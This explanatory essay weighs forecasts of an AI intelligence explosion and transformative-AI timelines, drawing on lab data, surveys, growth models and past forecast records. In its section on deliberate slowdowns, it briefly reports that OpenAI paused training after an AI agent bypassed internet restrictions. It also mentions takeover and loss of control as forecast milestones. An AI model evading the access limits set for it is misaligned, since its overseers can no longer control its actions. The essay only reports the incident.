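Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, respondents expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. This is good evidence that no broad acceleration has reached ordinary firms, but we can infer little from it about what is happening inside AI laboratories. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but even that is only indirect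 evidence, because outside investors pay for most of their research.

### Which data would settle the most?

Tadepalli calculates how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if we learned the true value of each input to his model. Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and publish. The ranking below combines their requests with Ord's. Measurements that Tadepalli's model leaves out are ranked by judgement.

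| Rank | Data | Current evidence | What it would help settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | Whether the returns to research are above 1 |
| 2 | Extra research produced by a better model | Mostly self-reports | Whether the loop is strong enough now |
| 3 | Spending on staff, experiments and AI labour | Rough for staff and chips, none for AI labour | Whether growing inputs explain faster progress |
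| 4 | How well researchers can replace experiments | Inconclusive | Whether a shortage of chips would stop an acceleration |
| 5 | Generation times | Rough magnitudes | How fast an acceleration could become |
| 6 | Longer time horizons | Good up to 16 hours | Little about whether an explosion is possible |

Efficiency is the first thing to measure because it is the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. Among the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows fastest, 85% lead to an explosion, compared with none among the fifth where it grows slowest. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much compute they have used to train models since 2024. Estimating efficiency at several model sizes would also show whether better algorithms help only the largest training runs.

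Anthropic could measure how much a better model adds to research by randomly assigning Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8 to research tasks and comparing the results. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on Epoch AI's index. On the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's loop would sustain its own acceleration if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised research productivity by at least 15%.

Detecting a 15% difference would take a large trial. If the time needed for a task varies by a factor of about 2.2 either way (a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logarithms), a common rule of thumb gives about 16 × (0.8/ln 1.15)², or 524, tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With models ten points apart, a gain of 15% per point would compound to a fourfold difference, and six tasks per model might be enough. But that trial would measure only the average gain over the ten points,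 which could miss a recent increase.

Growth in research inputs is the second-largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's model, at 11%. The model counts only staff as inputs, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what companies spend on running AI for research. Spending figures would help distinguish the effects of feedback from those of bigger budgets, but only if companies also published a price index, since compute, unlike researchers, gets cheaper every year.

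Substitution between researchers and experiments ranks fourth because Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which he considers one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. The ideal study would give teams random amounts of staff and compute, but that would be expensive. As a cheaper option, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, a shortage of compute would soon limit what extra AI researchers could add.

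METR's time horizon comes last, even though it may be the best-known measure of AI progress. Learning its exact growth rate would remove almost none of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations, because capability already grows fast enough for an explosion in most of them. The horizon would still show what AI can do unaided, but not how quickly it is getting cheaper to run.

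## Why do forecasts of the timing differ by decades?

Forecasting when AI will start to change the world very fast requires estimating at least two things: how long human-level AI will take to arrive, and how long after that the rapid change will begin. Moderate uncertainty about each is enough to produce a wide range of dates.

In this invented example, human-level AI arrives in 2027, 2030 or 2040, rapid change follows 1, 5 or 15 years later, and all nine combinations are equally likely.

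| Human-level AI arrives | Change after 1 year | Change after 5 years | Change after 15 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 2028 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 2030 | 2031 | 2035 | 2045 |
| 2040 | 2041 | 2045 | 2055 |

The dates run from 2028 to 2055, with a median of 2041. Adding the median arrival date of human-level AI to the median gap between that arrival and the change gives 2035, which is six years too early, because both the arrival date and the gap have a long tail of late possibilities. Even if we knew that human-level AI would arrive in 2030, the change could still come anywhere from 2031 to 2045. Measured by variance (the average squared distance from the mean), the gap accounts for 53% of the uncertainty and the arrival date for 47%.

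The two waits may also be related. If both depend on how hard AI research is, a late arrival goes with a long gap, and the only possible dates are 2028, 2035 and 2055. But a late arrival gives companies more time to build chips, which could shorten the gap. If the latest arrival goes with the shortest gap and the earliest with the longest, the dates are 2035, 2041 and 2042, so the same six numbers give a range of seven years instead of 27.

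### Small differences in feedback

The gap is hard to estimate partly because it depends so strongly on the growth exponent p, the power that determines how much capability speeds up its own growth. Suppose that capability initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year. The time needed to multiply it by G is then

t = (1 − G^(1−p))/((p − 1) × ln 2)

or log₂G if p is exactly 1.

| Total gain | p = 1.2 | p = 1 | p = 0.8 |
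| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100-fold | 4.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.9 years |
| 1,000-fold | 5.4 years | 10.0 years | 21.5 years |
| 1,000,000-fold | 6.8 years | 19.9 years | 107 years |

If capability started out doubling every three months, every time in the table would be a quarter as long. By the table's figures, people who disagree about whether "crazy" means a hundredfold or a millionfold gain will give dates less than three years apart at an exponent of 1.2, but almost a century apart at 0.8.

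Nobody can yet measure the exponent well enough to choose between these columns. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, the exponent is p = 2 − 1/r, where r is the returns to research, so exponents of 0.8 and 1.2 correspond to returns of 0.83 and 1.25. Tadepalli gives a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns. A thousandfold gain would take 2.4 years at the top of that interval and about 5,500 years at the bottom. The second figure assumes that nobody adds chips or researchers, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows how little current estimates narrow the range.

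### How long do people expect the gap to be?

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned AI researchers for a survey called *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how soon AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions, once machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2022 survey, but counted from the point when machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a much higher threshold. It also asked when AI would make technological progress dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The last column of the table is reconstructed by fitting a log-normal distribution to each pair of median answers.

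| Survey and respondents | Change that follows | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years | Implied median gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | AI far better than every human in most professions | 10% | 75% | 12 years |
| Müller and Bostrom, highly cited researchers | Same | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | AI vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% | 19 years |
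| AI Impacts, 2022 | Technological progress dramatically faster | 20% | 80% | 8 years |

The typical respondent thought a very fast transition was possible but unlikely. Both surveys predate ChatGPT's release, and being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting what happens after that research is automated. Still, the last two rows show that the choice of endpoint alone can more than double the expected gap.

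People who model the feedback loop usually expect a faster change. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated a 60% chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold a year, so three years of progress is about a thousandfold gain. To achieve that gain in one year, capability would initially have to double about every 68 days at an exponent of 1.2, or every 37 days at an exponent of 1.

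A 60% chance of such a burst is compatible with a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years. Three extra years of progress might not be enough to make AI vastly better than people at every profession. The starting points also differ, so most of the acceleration might be over before AI Impacts's two years begin.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from an even narrower event, the arrival of an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The next milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

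In August 2026, the group revised its model of how AI gets from one of these milestones to the next. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), earlier versions ignored the time developers need to retrain a model before they can benefit from better algorithms. Including this time made very fast takeoffs less likely, as one would expect from Ord's argument about generation times. The revised model leaves out AI that improves chip design and production, which would make takeoff faster.

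Each author corrects for such omissions by hand. Eli Lifland shortens the model's takeoff to allow for automated hardware research and a more automated economy. Brendan Halstead caps each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. In a quarter of the simulations, he also sets a minimum of six months, in case AI research has slow steps that the model lacks.

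Halstead's limits strongly affect the result. If the underlying model always gave a takeoff of 20 years, his version would give two, five, ten and 20 years equally often. Roughly three-quarters of his simulations must therefore finish within ten years, whatever the rest of the model implies. The limits are his judgement about chip production, not a measurement. They may be sensible, but a forecaster who expected factories to take longer to automate could reasonably choose much longer ones.

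### From a clever system to a changed world

Even a superintelligent AI may need time to learn particular jobs. In a July interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord compared such a system to an extraordinarily bright graduate. The system might be the best candidate for any entry-level job and still not be ready to run Apple, because it wouldn't know the company's culture or have the trust of its staff. He guessed that reaching a senior level could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

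Many copies could pool what they learned, and simulations might replace some experience. But no number of copies can learn from events that haven't happened yet, such as the next recession. Ord's argument is strongest for jobs that depend on rare events and personal trust, and much weaker for jobs like programming, where a system can practise and check its work in seconds.

Adding Ord's lag to the nine dates above would widen their range from 27 years to about 47, running from mid-2028 to 2075. That is an upper estimate, because companies start using AI before superintelligence arrives, so some of the learning will already be done by then. Adoption can also be very quick. Kokotajlo (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

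The lag matters much less for changes that can start inside a data centre, such as faster AI research or an attack on computer networks. Someone worried about losing control of AI and someone planning for unemployment could agree about when superintelligence will arrive and still need to prepare for dates many years apart.

### People may choose to slow down

Developers and governments can also change the date. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause that August to some of the company's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

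OpenAI paused again in September. This time it stopped other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

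A pause of a few weeks hardly matters when forecasts differ by decades. These pauses matter more as evidence that companies will stop some work when their systems behave dangerously, which makes a longer slowdown easier to imagine. But they are weak evidence that the whole industry would accept a longer slowdown, because each company stopped only its own work and could restart when it chose.

A lasting limit could have a much larger effect. Ord suggests several forms for a moratorium on superintelligence, including a cap on how much AI capability may rise each year. At an exponent of 1.2, if governments capped growth at one doubling a year, the thousandfold gain in the earlier table would take ten years instead of 5.4. At 0.8 it would still take 21.5 years, because growth would never reach the cap. The cap would therefore rule out the earliest dates without changing the late ones.

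A moratorium could also fail or backfire. Ord points out that chips might pile up while it lasted, leaving many developers just below the threshold and ready to race when it ended.

Forecasts differ in how they treat the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project now assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group hadn't previously been clear about this. Its published notes implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2030. Their overall chance is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%, but they could honestly publish either 50% or 35%.

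### Disagreement about facts

Differences over slowdowns and definitions don't fully explain the gap between forecasts. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among its AI experts and 2047 among its superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The standard for AGI is high, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

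Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by Ord, gave Kokotajlo's median as 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That standard is about as demanding as the institute's, or perhaps more demanding, so the difference in wording can't explain why his date is 20 years earlier.

The forecasts differ in their probabilities as well as their medians. The institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members would agree AGI existed before 2100. Combined with the panel's conditional median, this implies roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance that it comes later or never. Kokotajlo gives only a little over 10% to dates after 2050.

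| Forecaster | Event | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | AI automates all remote work | 2045 |
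| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |

The simplest method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* helps locate the factual disagreement. It extrapolates "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programming. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂19, or about 4.2, doublings. The table applies the method to other assumptions, counting from August 2026.

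| Uplift now | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Wait for an uplift of 20 | Automated coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, as Anthropic's staff reported | 3.5 months | 9 months | Mid-2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | 21 months | Mid-2028 |
| 1.04, roughly his lower bound | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 12 months | 51 months | Late 2030 |

All these dates fall within four years of each other. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 must therefore assume something that isn't in the table, either that the trend will break or that AI that can do all the programming will still be decades from matching experts at everything else.

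The group also extrapolated company revenue and METR's time horizon, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the group concedes that it may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed its views. All three methods also rely on the same forecast of effective compute, so an error in that forecast would move every date in the same direction.

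### Why Ord thinks an explosion is improbable but credible

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord doubts that automated programming leads quickly to everything else, and he thinks AI that improves AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. Besides programming, AI research involves choosing which experiments to run, noticing which conceptual problems matter and inventing new designs, and he thinks current systems haven't shown that they can do these things. Even AI with every human research skill might make steady or slowing progress as the remaining problems got harder.

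His uncertainty is largely about how AI advances. If progress comes mainly from making small changes and keeping the ones that work, which he calls "hill climbing", today's systems may be able to do most of that work, and growth could be explosive. If progress depends on rare ideas, such as the original proposal to build AI from networks of simple connected units, AI may speed up the routine work while people still wait for the next idea.

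There is now some evidence against Ord's view. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggesting that Claude Opus 5 is about as good as human experts at judging which research is promising. But those results cover only questions with checkable answers, where Ord would expect AI to do well. He says an AI can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times and learn from each result, whereas an AI learning to run a café this way might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

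He also thinks people misread progress on tests. AI keeps going from poor scores to nearly perfect ones, but nobody knows whether it has one more layer of ability to master or ten. Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI, either.

Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from about three years to over 100. The range is so wide partly because he allows for two different routes. Increases in computing power might be enough to reach AGI, but companies can't keep raising spending at recent rates, so he thinks this route should succeed by the early or mid-2030s if it succeeds at all. If it fails, AGI may need conceptual breakthroughs, and their timing can't be predicted from the trend in computing power.

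He gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, and told Wiblin that he couldn't rule it out within nine months. "Improbable but credible" is a reasonable position on the present evidence. About half of Tadepalli's simulations produce an explosion, but this is compatible with that position because the simulations leave out several obstacles.

### Disagreement about words

We can separate disagreements about facts from differences in definitions by comparing different people's answers to one question, and then similar people's answers to differently worded questions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Forethought shows that their medians were far apart, so they disagreed about the facts. But their ranges overlapped a great deal, and Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, while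 Erdil has moved his earlier.

The best evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024). Some respondents estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their median date was 2047. Others were asked the same question about every occupation, and their median date was 2116.

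An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. That gap is more than three times the difference between Kokotajlo's forecast and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about surgeons or AI researchers may notice obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Respondents also gave later dates when asked how likely human-level AI was within a certain number of years than when asked in what year the chance would reach a certain level.

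These effects make it hard to treat a survey median as a settled belief that respondents already held. They affect changes between surveys less than they affect the dates themselves. The "every task" date moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wording was the same, so most of the 13-year shift probably reflects a real change in opinion.

### How have earlier forecasts fared?

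Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. According to Forethought, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period. If the first forecast was made in 2020, the expected date moved from about 2070 to about 2030. At least one of those forecasts must be badly wrong, though we can't yet tell which. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

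Other forecasts were too early. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic and some other companies, but it hadn't for programming in general. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that AI wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, eight months after the latest date in his forecast.

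Kokotajlo has one of the better records for detailed forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", read four years later, to a garbled but basically reasonable history. The post's author helped write *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's next scenario, so he isn't an independent judge.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within a few years. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from roughly 65% in its April assessment. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

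The forecasters graded themselves, and the result depends on which measures they include. Their scenario's account of AI programming in early 2026 was close, but in the scenario China also concentrated its AI companies into a national effort by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The biggest numerical miss was public concern about AI, which barely changed in the survey they had chosen. A scenario can therefore be nearly right about technology but wrong about how people respond to it, and both affect when any upheaval would happen.

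The group's medians have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the following April, Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

New data explain only part of that change. Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder needed to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time, and he cut the task length to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂3 × 4). A median that moves by more than a year in one quarter shouldn't be read as accurate to within a year, even though it is sensible to change a forecast in response to evidence.

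Lifland's experience is weak evidence for trusting judgement over models. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate, although neither date has arrived.

These records are almost entirely about test scores, programming and the approach to human-level AI. No one has a record of forecasting the time between human-level AI and rapid change, because people don't agree that AI has reached human level. The people who forecast AI most accurately in the early 2020s may deserve more trust about when human-level AI will arrive, but their success is much weaker evidence about whether rapid change will follow in one year or fifteen.
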